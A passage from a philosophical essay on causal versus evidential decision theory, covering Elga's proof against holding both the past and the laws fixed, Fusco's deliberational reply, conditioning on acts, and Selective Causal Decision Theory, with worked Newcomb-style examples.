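|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

If M is 1,000,000 and T is 1,000, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with H being true corresponding to the million being in the opaque box. H concerns only the state of the world in 1900. It can be true even if D is false, since it only requires that D *would* lead from that state to a raised hand. She has no influence over H, and she gets T more by keeping her hand down, whether or not H is true. The second demand, *Two-box*, is that such situations are possible and that she should keep her hand down in them.

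### The contradiction

If D is true and she raises her hand, then the state of the world in 1900 led, under D, to her raising it, so H is true. If D is true and she keeps her hand down, H is false. No history that obeys D contains either of the other two combinations, so any supposition rule must give them probability zero. Letters stand for the remaining probabilities.

| On the supposition that she | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
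|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises her hand | a | b | **0** | c |
| keeps it down | **0** | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1, and none of the letters can be negative.

In "Betting on the laws", endorsing D is worth a, the probability that D is true on the supposition that she raises her hand. Denying it is worth d + f, the probability that D is false on the supposition that she keeps her hand down. So Bet requires

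d + f < a.

In "Newcomb on the past", raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Two-box therefore requires

M(a + b) < Md + T, or a + b − d < T/M.

This has to hold for all positive values of M and T. Since T/M can be as small as we like, a + b − d can't be above zero, which gives

a ≤ d − b.

Together, the two results give d + f < a ≤ d − b, so f + b < 0. But neither f nor b can be negative, so no supposition rule meets both demands.

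To satisfy Two-box, a rule must make H at least as probable on the supposition that she keeps her hand down as on the supposition that she raises it. But if she keeps her hand down, H can be true only if D is false. The rule must therefore assign substantial probability to D being false on that supposition, which makes denying D look attractive in the other case.

### How the familiar rules fail

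Suppose the agent's credence in D is 0.8, she thinks she is equally likely to raise her hand or keep it down, and her act is no evidence about D. Suppose also that if D is false, H has probability 0.5 whatever she does. For the two counterfactual rules, assume that if D is actually false, supposing a different act leaves D false and doesn't change the probability of H. The table gives the four resulting probabilities.

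| Supposition rule | D true, if she raises | D false, if she doesn't | H true, if she raises | H true, if she doesn't | Demand it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Two-box |
| Counterfactual, with small miracles | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Bet |
| Counterfactual, with the laws fixed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Two-box |
| Lewis's formula, with H and not-H as the hypotheses | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Bet |
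| Lewis's formula, with D and not-D as the hypotheses | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Two-box |

With M at 1,000,000 and T at 1,000, an evidential reasoner values raising her hand at 900,000 and keeping it down at 101,000, so she raises it. If her suppositions allow small miracles, the values are 500,000 and 501,000, so she keeps it down. But under the same rule, denying D is worth 0.6 and endorsing it 0.4, even though she is 80% confident that D is true.

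The last two rows show that Lewis's formula can fail to meet either demand, depending on what his dependency hypotheses specify. If they settled both H and D, Pruss's problem of undefined values would return, because "H and D" contradicts her keeping her hand down.

### Why she cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed

Elga's second proof starts from the standard causal advice to compare acts while keeping one's opinions about everything outside one's influence, and doesn't use the verdicts about the two cases. A supposition rule should therefore leave the probability of a proposition at the agent's ordinary credence, whichever act she supposes, if she is certain she has no influence over it. She is certain that she has no influence over either H or D.

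For H, this requires a + b = d. For D, it requires a = e, where both are equal to her ordinary credence in D. The second row of the probability table adds up to 1, so

d + e + f = (a + b) + a + f = 1,

which gives a = ½ − (b + f)/2. Her credence in D therefore can't be above one half, although she began by thinking D more likely than not.

With a credence of 0.8 in D, H must have a probability of at least 0.8 on the supposition that she raises her hand, because H is then true wherever D is. On the supposition that she keeps it down, H is false wherever D is true, so its probability can be at most 0.2. H therefore can't have the same probability for both acts.

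A causal decision theorist could try to dismiss the first proof by saying that our judgement about one of the two cases is unreliable. That reply doesn't help with the second proof, which shows that she can't follow her theory's central advice if she applies it both to the past and to a law she thinks likely.

Elga adapted this argument from Toby Solomon's *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021), which begins with the undefined values that Pruss had noticed and explains why a two-boxer can't ignore them. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has a credence of 0.2 that factors outside her influence already guarantee that she takes both boxes. By the two-boxer's reasoning, that state keeps its weight of 0.2 when she evaluates taking one box, because she can't influence it. But taking one box is inconsistent with that state, so the combination has no value to multiply by 0.2,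 and the whole sum is undefined. The same happens for any credence above zero, even if the rest of the universe isn't deterministic.

Solomon sees three possible responses, each with a serious drawback. Agents could always assume that their choices are not predetermined, whatever their evidence. They could give up the reasoning that supports taking both boxes unconditionally. Or they could let outcomes they regard as impossible contribute to the sum, which leads to the wrong answers in Ahmed's cases.

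Elga avoids the undefined terms by giving the contradictory combinations a probability of zero, but he must then assign their weight to other worlds. If those are worlds where D is false, the agent has reason to deny D. If they are worlds with a different past, she loses the dominance argument for keeping her hand down.

### What can be given up

One way to reject Bet is to adopt a Humean view of laws and say that the agent influences which laws hold. Elga notes that Adam Bales, in the thesis *Decision and Dependence*, has some sympathy for this idea. Another way is to say that agents should attend to counterfactual dependence rather than causal influence, which is a natural position for someone who keeps both Gibbard and Harper's formula and Lewis's small miracles.

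Evidential decision theorists have never accepted the reasoning behind Two-box. A causal theorist can reject it too by following Dorr or Loewer and letting the microscopic past vary with her act. Elga suggests that this drawback is tolerable because the agent is so eccentric in caring whether the world of 1900 was in a state that would lead, by certain laws, to a raised hand. Kment rejects Two-box, as do Sandgren and Williamson, by restricting dominance reasoning to cases where facts outside the agent's influence don't rule out her acts. Joyce denies that a dominance argument applies to cases of this kind.

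The remaining option is to keep both verdicts and deny that a single supposition rule determines the value of every act. Ralph Wedgwood's "benchmark theory" is an example. It scores an act in each state by how far its outcome is above or below a benchmark for that state, such as the average outcome of the available acts, and then weights these scores by the agent's credence in each state given the act. In "Newcomb on the past", the outcome of raising her hand is T/2 below the average whether H is true or false, so that act gets the lower score however strongly it indicates that H is true. In "Betting on the laws", with D and not-D as the states, endorsing D scores 0.8 × ½ − 0.2 × ½ = 0.3 and denying it scores −0.3. These results match both of Elga's verdicts, though Elga notes that Robert Bassett has proposed a counterexample to the theory.

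One could also give the two forbidden cells positive probability, as some philosophers have suggested by allowing impossible worlds into the account of counterfactuals. The agent could then use her ordinary credences in H and D for both acts. Endorsing D would be worth 0.8 and denying it 0.2, while in the other case keeping her hand down would be worth exactly T more than raising it. This meets both demands. It also satisfies the wish to hold fixed both the laws and other facts beyond the agent's control, which Schwarz describes in *Decision-making under determinism*. But probability theory normally gives contradictions zero probability, so a defender would have to supply a new foundation.

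Elga also mentions letting the supposition rule vary with the decision. The agent could hold D fixed when she bets on the laws and H fixed when her payoff depends on the past. But it is hard to say what determines which rule applies, especially in a choice that combines the two cases. McNamara develops a theory of this kind, in which the relevant counterfactuals depend on which questions are salient. It doesn't meet both demands, because McNamara agrees with the evidential theorist about Ahmed's bet on the past. Elga doesn't choose among these options, and admits that he wishes he didn't have to.

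### Fusco's reply

Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but denies that it refutes causal decision theory. She points out that the proof applies one credence function to both cases, but an agent's credences may change during deliberation, and may change differently when the prizes differ.

She begins by treating the laws as a predictor. The agent is certain that some system of laws correctly predicts her act, and she thinks this system is probably D, but she isn't certain. She also doesn't know what D predicts she will do, because she doesn't know the exact state of the world in 1900. As she inclines towards raising her hand, she becomes more confident that D predicts it, and so more confident of H, but her confidence in D itself needn't change.

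Causal decision theorists already accept that an act's value can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to do it, which is called *decision dependence*. In Gibbard and Harper's example "Death in Damascus", a traveller knows that Death will wait for her in the city he wrote in his appointment book weeks ago, and that the book is almost always right about where she will go. Fusco supposes that surviving is worth 10 and that the traveller is 60% confident that Death wrote Damascus. Going to Aleppo is then worth 6 and going to Damascus 4. But as she sets off for Aleppo, she becomes more confident that Death wrote Aleppo, and Damascus begins to look better.

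Other cases reward the agent for whichever option she chooses. In one of Fusco's examples, a woman can stay in Hoboken, New Jersey, or take a free bus to Secaucus. Yesterday a very reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the woman would stay, and $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that the woman would take the bus. The woman has always stayed before, so her credence that the predictor expected her to stay is 0.75. Given that credence, staying has an expected value of $7.50 and leaving has an expected value of $3.75.

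Skyrms proposed that deliberation gradually raises the probability of acts that currently look better than the agent's average prospect. Under that rule, the woman becomes certain that she will stay, and she gets $10. Fusco would also permit her to leave on the bus. Fusco's test is *ratifiability*, which an act passes if no alternative looks better as the agent becomes certain of doing it. Leaving looks worse at first, but once the woman is certain she will leave, leaving is worth $15 and staying is worth nothing.

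Fusco then adds a Newcomb problem. A second predictor has put $20 in the woman's bank account if the prediction was that she would stay. The woman can also collect $5 in Secaucus, whatever the prediction was, so leaving is now $5 better whether or not she has the $20. As she rides the bus, she becomes less confident that she has the $20, but leaving still looks better.

So a woman with one set of starting credences can stay in the first problem and leave in the second, and she has different credences by the time she acts. Fusco thinks the same is true of Elga's agent. The agent's credences can move towards raising her hand and towards H in "Betting on the laws", and in the opposite direction in "Newcomb on the past". On Fusco's view, Elga has shown that no single credence function can support both choices, but an agent with a single *starting* credence function can still make both.

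Elga found it odd to give the agent the same credences in both cases, because if she knows what she wants, she should have different beliefs about her own desires in each. He answered that an agent can maximise expected value without knowing all her values, or that one could define her credences over possibilities that don't specify her values. Fusco finds it odd to describe the weakness as ignorance of one's values. She thinks the point is that an agent's expectations adapt to the prizes on offer.

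A defender of the proof might make the agent face both cases at once, since she can't have two sets of credences at the same time. Fusco replies that combining the payoffs creates a third decision problem. If being right about D is worth k, keeping her hand down dominates raising it only when T is greater than k. Otherwise, a causal decision theorist can accept either choice without giving up their answer to Newcomb's problem.

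### Whether deliberation escapes the proof

Fusco is right that Elga's first proof assumes shared credences, and her reply rejects that assumption. But the New Jersey cases don't show that rejecting it solves the problem, because the same credences support staying in the first problem and leaving in the second, even before the woman deliberates. With a credence of 0.75 that the predictors foresaw her staying, she values staying at $7.50 and leaving at $3.75 in the first problem, and staying at $15 and leaving at $20 in the second.

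Elga's two cases conflict at every stage of deliberation. Fusco holds that in "Newcomb on the past" it is always better for the agent to keep her hand down, however likely she thinks she is to do so. She should therefore keep it down in that case even with the credences she would have at the end of deliberating about "Betting on the laws", when she is nearly certain that she will raise it. Elga's proof then applies to those credences on their own, so they can't make endorsing D better than denying it. The same is true of her credences at every other stage.

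With small miracles and a credence of 0.8 in D, for example, denying D is worth 0.2 more than endorsing it whatever she expects to do, just as it was worth 0.01 more for Alice. If she holds the laws fixed instead, endorsing D is worth 0.8 and denying it 0.2 at every stage. But raising her hand in "Newcomb on the past" is then also better at every stage, as long as T is small compared with M.

Elga's second proof is a more direct problem, since it concerns only one credence function at a time. Fusco accepts that the forbidden cells have zero probability, and that supposing an act shouldn't change the probability of anything the agent is certain she can't influence. But this agent is certain that she influences neither H nor D, and her credence in D stays above one half while she deliberates. Fusco's assumptions are therefore inconsistent at the end of deliberation as well as at the beginning.

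Fusco hopes to avoid saying whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. She describes a version of the first New Jersey case in which the predictor uses a deterministic theory that the woman is certain is true. Fusco points out that the woman can decide what to do without answering that question, which is correct because the money depends only on what the predictor foresaw. But in "Betting on the laws", the payoff depends on whether D is true, so the agent can't calculate the value of either act until she knows whether D would still be true if she did it. To get both of Elga's verdicts, Fusco would have to use different supposition rules in the two cases or give weight to the forbidden cells, and either option gives up the single rule that Elga's proof assumes.

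## How evidential decision theory chooses between consistent histories

An evidential reasoner takes the complete histories that she thinks may be actual, sorts them by what she does in them, and compares the groups. She therefore never has to ask whether the laws or the past would have been different if she had acted differently.

### Conditioning on an act

To *condition* on an act is to discard every history in which the agent does something else and to keep the remaining histories in their old proportions. Let h be a history and Cr(A) her credence that she will do A. Each history in which she does A gets the new credence

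Cr(h | A) = Cr(h) / Cr(A),

and every other history gets 0. Dividing by Cr(A) makes the surviving credences add up to 1 again. The evidential value of A is the average value of the surviving histories, weighted by these new credences.

Take the agent who is 70% confident that she will take her umbrella and 40% confident of rain.

| Histories in which she | Credence | Value | Credence given that she takes it | Credence given that she leaves it |
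|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes it and it rains | 0.28 | 6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| takes it and it stays dry | 0.42 | 8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| leaves it and it rains | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| leaves it and it stays dry | 0.18 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 |

The averages are 7.2 for taking it and 6 for leaving it. These match the causal values, because her act is no evidence about the weather.

Suppose Suzie is 70% confident that she will lower her hand in Ahmed's bet on the past. She gives credence 0.7 to histories in which she lowers it and P is true, and 0.3 to histories in which she raises it and P is false. She is certain of determinism, so she gives zero credence to the two combinations that pay or cost $10. If she conditions on raising her hand, only the histories in which P is false remain, and their credence becomes 0.3/0.3 = 1, so raising is worth −1. Likewise, lowering is worth 1. Any other starting credence strictly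 between 0 and 1 gives the same two values.

The $10 combinations stay excluded without a special rule. She already gives those histories probability zero, and conditioning divides that zero by 0.3, which is still zero.

Kment says that the counterfactual rule moves the credence of each discarded history to the closest histories in which the agent does the act. If those histories contain small miracles, Suzie's 0.7 goes to histories in which P is true, she raises her hand in violation of a law of nature, and she wins $10. Conditioning instead spreads the 0.7 over the histories in which she raises her hand and to which she already gave some credence.

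### Roads that were always separate

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed writes that decisions, on the evidential view, are "choices between roads that were separate all along". He rejects the common picture of a decision as a fork in a road, with one past leading up to the agent and several futures leading away from her. The separate roads differ in the unknown causes of the agent's choice as well as in its effects. Usually the differences in the past are microphysical and nobody cares about them, but Suzie has bet on one of them.

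The picture fits determinism well. Lawful roads cannot fork, since under deterministic laws two histories that match at one time match at all times.

Dorr's law-keeping counterfactuals also compare histories that differ from the beginning, but they compare each history only with the lawful histories nearest to it. In Newcomb's problem, the nearest history in which a one-boxer takes both boxes differs only microscopically until she chooses, so the million is still in the opaque box. The evidential theorist conditions on the act, and so considers every history that contains it and that she thinks may be actual, however different its past. In 99% of the histories in which she takes both boxes, weighted by her credence, the predictor left the opaque box empty. So Dorr and the evidential theorist agree about Suzie's bet but disagree about Newcomb's problem.

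Conditioning also handles *Betting on History*, the case that was a problem for Dorr's theory. If the scientist's choice of conclusion gives her no evidence about H, her credence in H is 0.99 given either act. Endorsing H is then worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. She doesn't need to decide whether H would have been true if she had written something else.

Consistency can connect events in different places as well as at different times. The main example in the essay *Can you control the past?* is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs that receive the same inputs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives typical payoffs, in which each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a program that defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. The two programs act the same way in every consistent history, so the evidential value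 of cooperating is 2 and that of defecting is 1. A causal reasoner with credence p that the other program will cooperate values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, and so defects. *Can you control the past?* concludes that an agent can "control" events with which she has no causal interaction. A causal decision theorist will reply that "control" is the wrong word for a correlation that the agent cannot bring about.

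### Where the consistency comes from

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed complains that causal decision theory fails to rank acts by how they perform in the single actual world. If this test is taken literally, evidential decision theory fails it too, since at most one of the histories that an evidential reasoner compares is actual.

An evidential reasoner compares only histories that may be actual for all she knows, whereas a causal reasoner also uses some that she is certain are not actual. The histories an evidential reasoner compares therefore depend on her beliefs about physics, which may be wrong. For example, if she is certain that Newtonian mechanics is exactly true, which it isn't, then every history she considers breaks the actual laws and so is physically impossible.

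Unlawful histories also come back if she is slightly unsure of the laws. Suppose Suzie thinks, given either act, that there is a 1% chance that a law has failed and that her act has come apart from P. The evidential values are then

EV(raise) = 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 10 = −0.89

EV(lower) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89

It is hard to hold either result against the theory, since an agent has only her own evidence to tell her which laws hold.

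Logical mistakes do more damage. Suppose that Suzie is certain of determinism but hasn't worked out that P rules out her raising her hand. She might give credence 0.1 to raising it with P true, 0.3 to raising it with P false, 0.5 to lowering it with P true and 0.1 to lowering it with P false. These credences are incoherent, because two of the combinations contradict what she is certain of. Conditioning preserves the error:

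EV(raise) = 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.75

EV(lower) = (5/6) × 1 − (1/6) × 10 ≈ −0.83

She now raises her hand and loses a dollar. The histories in an evidential calculation are consistent only if her credences are coherent, but every decision theory requires coherent credences. A causal reasoner who uses small miracles to evaluate counterfactuals gives weight to unlawful histories even when her credences are perfectly coherent.

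### Impossible acts and rare ones

Conditioning on an act divides by the act's credence, so it is undefined when that credence is zero. If Suzie becomes certain that she will lower her hand, she gives no credence to any history in which she raises it, and the evidential value of raising it is undefined. She therefore can't use evidential decision theory to rank lowering her hand above raising it. If her credence in raising it were one in a million, raising it would still have a value of −1. The causal formula with small miracles gives raising it a value of 10, but that value comes entirely from unlawful histories.

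Soares and Fallenstein raise the problem for a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. A sufficiently accurate description of the environment gives probability zero to every action the procedure will not take. One can add artificial uncertainty about the action, but they regard this as a partial and unsatisfactory remedy.

Their next example shows why. An agent is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disturb it. Given that it takes the best action, then, it has probably suffered damage, and it would pay a significant sum to have someone reset it. Suppose that the best action is worth 100, the inferior one is worth 60, and the repair costs 50. If every history in which the agent takes the best action contains a cosmic-ray strike, then

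EV(best action) = 100 − 50 = 50

EV(inferior action) = 60

So the agent takes the inferior action. All these histories are consistent and lawful, but they show what would lead the agent to take the best action, not how good that action is. A causal reasoner ignores the correlation between the best action and cosmic ray strikes, because the action doesn't cause the strikes. If she thinks the probability of a strike is one in a thousand, she values the best action at 99.95.

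An evidential theorist can answer that the agent's low opinion of the best action sustains itself. The agent thinks that only damage could lead it to that action because it is already sure that it won't choose the action on its merits. If it thought that it had reasoned well in half the histories containing the best action, that action would be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75, and the agent would choose it. But the theory doesn't require the agent to think so. An agent with the original credences is coherent and follows the theory correctly, yet it ends up with 60 when it could have had 100.

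### Credences about one's own acts

Some philosophers doubt that a person can have a credence such as Suzie's 0.7 while she is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued against such credences, and Levi summed up the view by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One of their arguments, which Rabinowicz examines in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), assumes that a credence is a willingness to bet at certain odds. Suppose someone offers you a bet that you will take your umbrella today. You can win by taking it, so whether you accept depends on whether the prize makes up for the nuisance of carrying it. The odds don't measure how likely you thought you were to take it. A second argument is that probabilities for one's own choices would be useless to the person deciding. Levi says in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that this was his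 main point, and that he and Spohn did not think such credences contradictory in themselves.

Alan Hájek argues the opposite in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote several of his objections. In one, you are deliberating whether to go on holiday to Italy or Iraq, and you believe that your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. If you can have no credence that you will go to Iraq, you can have none that she will worry either. In another, you have formed credences about what some agent will choose, and then discover that the agent is you. It would be odd if your credences then vanished, especially since you usually have better evidence about your own choices than onlookers do.

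Liu and Price reply that gaps of this sort are common and harmless. Their example is Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking about it. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and she hasn't yet arrived at a new one. They think deliberation is also a kind of updating, about what one will do. They allow that one could call the old 75% a credence and mark it as under review, so the dispute is partly about words. Their view rests on "transparency", the idea that a person normally finds out what she intends by considering what to do, not by looking for evidence about herself. Liu and Price count Ahmed, Joyce and Rabinowicz among those who find the case against act credences weak or clearly mistaken.

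If Spohn and Levi are right, Suzie can still apply the evidential formula, because it uses credences *given* each act. She can be certain that P is false given that she raises her hand, even if she has no view about whether she will. She would have to take such conditional credences as basic, since she could no longer calculate them by division, but no option would have credence zero while she was still considering it. Causal calculations sometimes do need the agent's credence that she will perform an act. In McNamara's bet, accepting was worth 2p − 1, where p was the agent's credence that she would accept, and without p she can't tell whether accepting is better than declining.

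The cosmic-ray case is harder to dismiss this way. Vavova describes the thesis as the claim that it is not rational for a deliberating agent to consider evidence about what she is likely to do. An agent that followed this rule might have to set aside its belief that it would never choose the best action on the merits. But if it merely lacks a credence in that action, it can still believe that the action is correlated with cosmic-ray damage.

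### Advice from a better-informed self

Causal decision theorists mainly object that an evidential reasoner treats the past as something she can choose. Schwarz's complaint about Dorr's theory in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* applies here too, because Suzie's lowering her hand would not cause the past she wants.

Kment sets out a related argument for two-boxing, based on Nozick's discussion, in which a better-informed version of the agent replaces the friend who has seen inside the opaque box. The agent can be sure, without looking, that she would take both boxes if she knew what the opaque box contained, and it seems reasonable to defer to that better-informed self.

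Evidential decision theorists can't reply that their informed selves would take one box. Once an agent is certain that the million is there, her act is no longer evidence about it, and the evidential calculation also favours taking both. An agent who may look into the box before choosing knows that, if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. If the predictor is 99% reliable about people who look, then looking is worth $11,000 to her, while taking one box without looking is worth $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid information that anyone else would want. Lewis called this sort of behaviour "an irrational policy of managing the news".

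Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who exploits evidential decision theory. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The blackmailer, an honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message demanding $100 million in just two situations: if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The message explains all this. Given the message, the agent loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so an evidential reasoner pays.

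Paying does not prevent a scandal. An agent that would pay receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars. An agent that would refuse expects to lose 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million. An evidential reasoner that could bind itself before the researcher made any prediction would commit to refusing. Once the message arrives, however, it pays, even though it compares only consistent histories.

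Defenders of one-boxing can question what the better-informed self's advice achieves. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that someone who has decided to take both boxes, and so expects to find only $1,000, can justify that choice only by the aim of getting more than he would if he took one box. The essay denies that this aim is intelligible. Causal decision theorists will find it intelligible, since a person facing an empty box does better to leave with $1,000 than with nothing.

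The argument is weaker in Suzie's bet. Whether P is true or false, a friend who knew the laws of nature and the exact state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC would recommend that she raise her hand, just as the friend in Newcomb's problem recommends taking both boxes.

But this friend also knows what Suzie is going to do. If P is true, she will lower her hand, and the advice will have no effect. If P is false, she will raise it and lose a dollar. So everyone who follows the advice loses a dollar, and those who would supposedly have won $10 by following it never follow it.

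Kment concludes that a fully informed self would not assign any value to an act that the facts rule out. To assign one, she would have to consider worlds where some facts don't hold, even though she is certain of them and her decision doesn't affect them. So when P is true, she has no value for raising her hand that she could rank above the dollar she would get for lowering it.

A follower of Lewis can say that the advice was correct even though Suzie was bound to ignore it, because she *would* have won $10 by raising her hand. This reply is consistent, but it makes the argument depend on Lewis's account of counterfactuals. In Newcomb's problem the argument was persuasive without any such account, because knowing what is in the box ordinarily leaves both acts possible. But if the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct forecast, that knowledge rules out one of the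 acts. Anyone who saw the million would know that she was going to take one box, and Kment thinks that in this version she should. In Ahmed's chancy version of the bet, a friend who knows whether Q is true still doesn't know which act Suzie will choose, so the argument for raising her hand is still persuasive.

### Horgan's backtracking route to one box

In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, Terence Horgan (1981) reached the evidential answer to Newcomb's problem by reasoning with the backtracking counterfactuals that causal decision theorists exclude.

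*Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019) traces the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers to a counterfactual. Both sides can agree that the agent takes one box and that the forecast is correct, but they disagree about the closest world in which she takes both. Two-boxers keep the forecast the same, so it is wrong in that world, while one-boxers keep it correct, so the forecast is different. If the agent is 99% confident that the predictor would have been right whichever act she chose, Gibbard and Harper's formula gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, the same values as evidential decision theory.

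Ahmed says in a note to *Causal Decision Theory is false* that, with Horgan's counterfactuals, the formula would no longer recommend raising Suzie's hand, but would no longer deserve to be called causal. Fourny thinks both readings of the counterfactuals are reasonable and reflect different definitions of free choice. One definition requires the past to be the same in every world open to the agent, while the other requires the prediction to be correct in all of them.

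Philosophers have usually thought that anyone who accepts the backtracking counterfactuals should take one box. John Martin Fischer disagreed, claiming that a two-boxer could accept them and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that this defence fails. If a one-boxer's million would not have been there had she taken both boxes, she would not have gained an extra $1,000 by taking them.

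Determinism gives Horgan only limited support. It implies that if the agent had chosen differently and the laws had held, the past would have been different in some way. But Dorr's microscopic differences are enough for that, and they leave the forecast and the money unchanged. Horgan's conclusion also requires holding fixed the predictor's success rather than the contents of the box, and a fallible predictor's success is not a law of nature. Suzie's bet is different because P is false in every lawful history in which she raises her hand.

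Horgan's *Essays on paradoxes* (2017) traces Newcomb's problem to the ordinary concept of practical rationality, which contains standards that can conflict. Some philosophers have stayed with one-boxing, for various reasons. *The philosopher's paradox* lists Horgan, Dummett, Price and Spohn among them, though Spohn was an early opponent of assigning credences to one's own acts.

### When causal credences collapse into evidential ones

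The two theories are also related by a short proof in Gibbard and Harper's original paper. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that philosophers have overlooked its importance. It concerns an agent's credence in a counterfactual about her act, *given* that she does the act. For an act A and an outcome S,

Cr(A □→ S | A) = Cr((A □→ S) and A) / Cr(A)

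= Cr(S and A) / Cr(A)

= Cr(S | A).

The middle step relies on the principle that if A is true, then "S would be true if A were" is true exactly when S is. This holds on Lewis's semantics because no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world itself. Some philosophers reject the principle, but Gibbard and Harper accept it.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is equally likely to take one box or both has credence 0.5 that she would find a million if she took one box. If she learns that she is taking one box, her credence in that counterfactual rises to 0.99, which is her credence that she will find the million given that she takes one box.

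Fusco uses the lemma against a proposal by Andy Egan. In Egan's example "Murder Lesion", Mary is considering whether to shoot a dictator, and she thinks she probably won't. A brain lesion causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.1, but 0.9 given that she shoots. Suppose that a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0, and that she will miss if and only if she has the lesion. The causal value of shooting is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so causal decision theory recommends it. Egan thinks that she should use the causal beliefs she would have after learning that she was shooting. Shooting then has a value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so on his proposal she should not shoot.

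By the lemma, the credences Egan's rule uses are the evidential ones, so his rule also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Egan had hoped to improve on causal decision theory while still taking both boxes. Fusco shows that the same proof works for Lewis's version of causal decision theory, which can use counterfactuals about chances, such as "if she flipped the coin, the chance of heads would be one half".

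Fusco sees two ways for a causal decision theorist to respond. One is to say that Egan's argument only restates the familiar evidential argument, which two-boxers already know how to resist. The other, which Fusco prefers, is to deny that agents should revise their credences in chance counterfactuals by conditioning. Sentences such as "it might rain" offer a precedent. Someone who had ruled out rain and comes to accept that sentence should give rain some credence, but conditioning can never raise a credence from zero.

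The lemma also shows exactly where the causal and evidential values diverge. By averaging over whether the agent does the act, one can write the causal value as

U(A) = Cr(A) × EV(A) + Cr(not A) × U(A | not A),

where the last term is the value that the counterfactuals give to A in the cases where she does something else. In Suzie's bet with small miracles, the first term covers the lawful outcome of each act and the second covers the unlawful one. If she becomes certain that she is raising her hand, the second term disappears from the value of raising it, and a causal reasoner agrees with an evidential one that raising it is worth −1. They still disagree about lowering it. The causal reasoner values it at −10, on the strength of a history that breaks a law, and the evidential reasoner can no longer give it any value.

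## Removing impossible combinations from the calculation

Causal decision theory recommends that Suzie raise her hand only because it counts the $10 she would win if a law of nature had failed. Evidential decision theory leaves out that $10, but it also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Two recent theories are meant to exclude the unlawful winnings while keeping the causal argument for taking both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson remove individual cells from the decision table, while Kment evaluates each act assuming that nothing outside the agent's influence rules out that act.

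### Counterfactuals that are true but irrelevant

Sandgren and Williamson begin with Simone, who is certain of determinism. Someone offers her a bet on H, a claim about the past in which her credence is 0.99. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if H is false. She has also worked out that H and the laws of nature together determine that she will not bet. With the past held fixed, betting is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, and refusing is worth nothing. But the laws of nature rule out her winning the car, because if she bets, H is false and she loses $10.

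It may well be true that Simone would win a car if she bet. Sandgren and Williamson do not dispute this, but they deny that it gives her a reason to bet. She cares about betting only as a means to the car, and betting can't be a means to the car if facts she can't influence already ensure that she won't both bet and win. She does win in some nearby worlds with different laws, but betting for that reason would be *wishful*.

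The counterfactual is irrelevant because Simone *knows* what H implies. A determinist deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't know which of her options the past and the laws of nature exclude, so the counterfactuals about both options remain relevant.

A committed causal decision theorist may insist that Simone should bet, and could cite Lewis's point that Simone is able to bet without herself breaking a law. Sandgren and Williamson grant that Simone is able to bet, but ask whether it makes sense to aim at a result that she could get only if the laws were different.

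### Selective Causal Decision Theory

Their theory, *Selective Causal Decision Theory*, has three steps:

1. Strike out every act-state combination that is not worth taking seriously. This includes any combination that the agent is certain would involve a violation of the laws.
2. For each act separately, remove the states struck out for that act and scale up her credences in the remaining ones so that they add up to 1.
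3. Calculate causal expected value with the new credences.

If S_A is the claim that one of the states struck out for act A obtains, the formula is

U_R(A) = Σ Cr(K | not S_A) · V(A and K).

In Suzie's bet, she strikes out raising her hand when P is true and lowering it when P is false. Each act then has only one state left, which gets a credence of 1:

U_R(raise) = Cr(not P | not P) × (−1) = −1

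U_R(lower) = Cr(P | P) × 1 = 1

Suzie should lower her hand. The ordinary causal formula can leave out the $10 prize only if she gives P a credence of zero, but that would also leave out the dollar she gains by lowering her hand when P is true.

The theory also applies to agents who are unsure about determinism. Suppose that there are three states. In P the past and the laws determine that Suzie lowers her hand, in Q they determine that she raises it, and in R they leave it open. The payoffs in P and Q are those of the original bet. In R, she wins $10 by raising her hand and loses $10 by lowering it. If her credences are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, then

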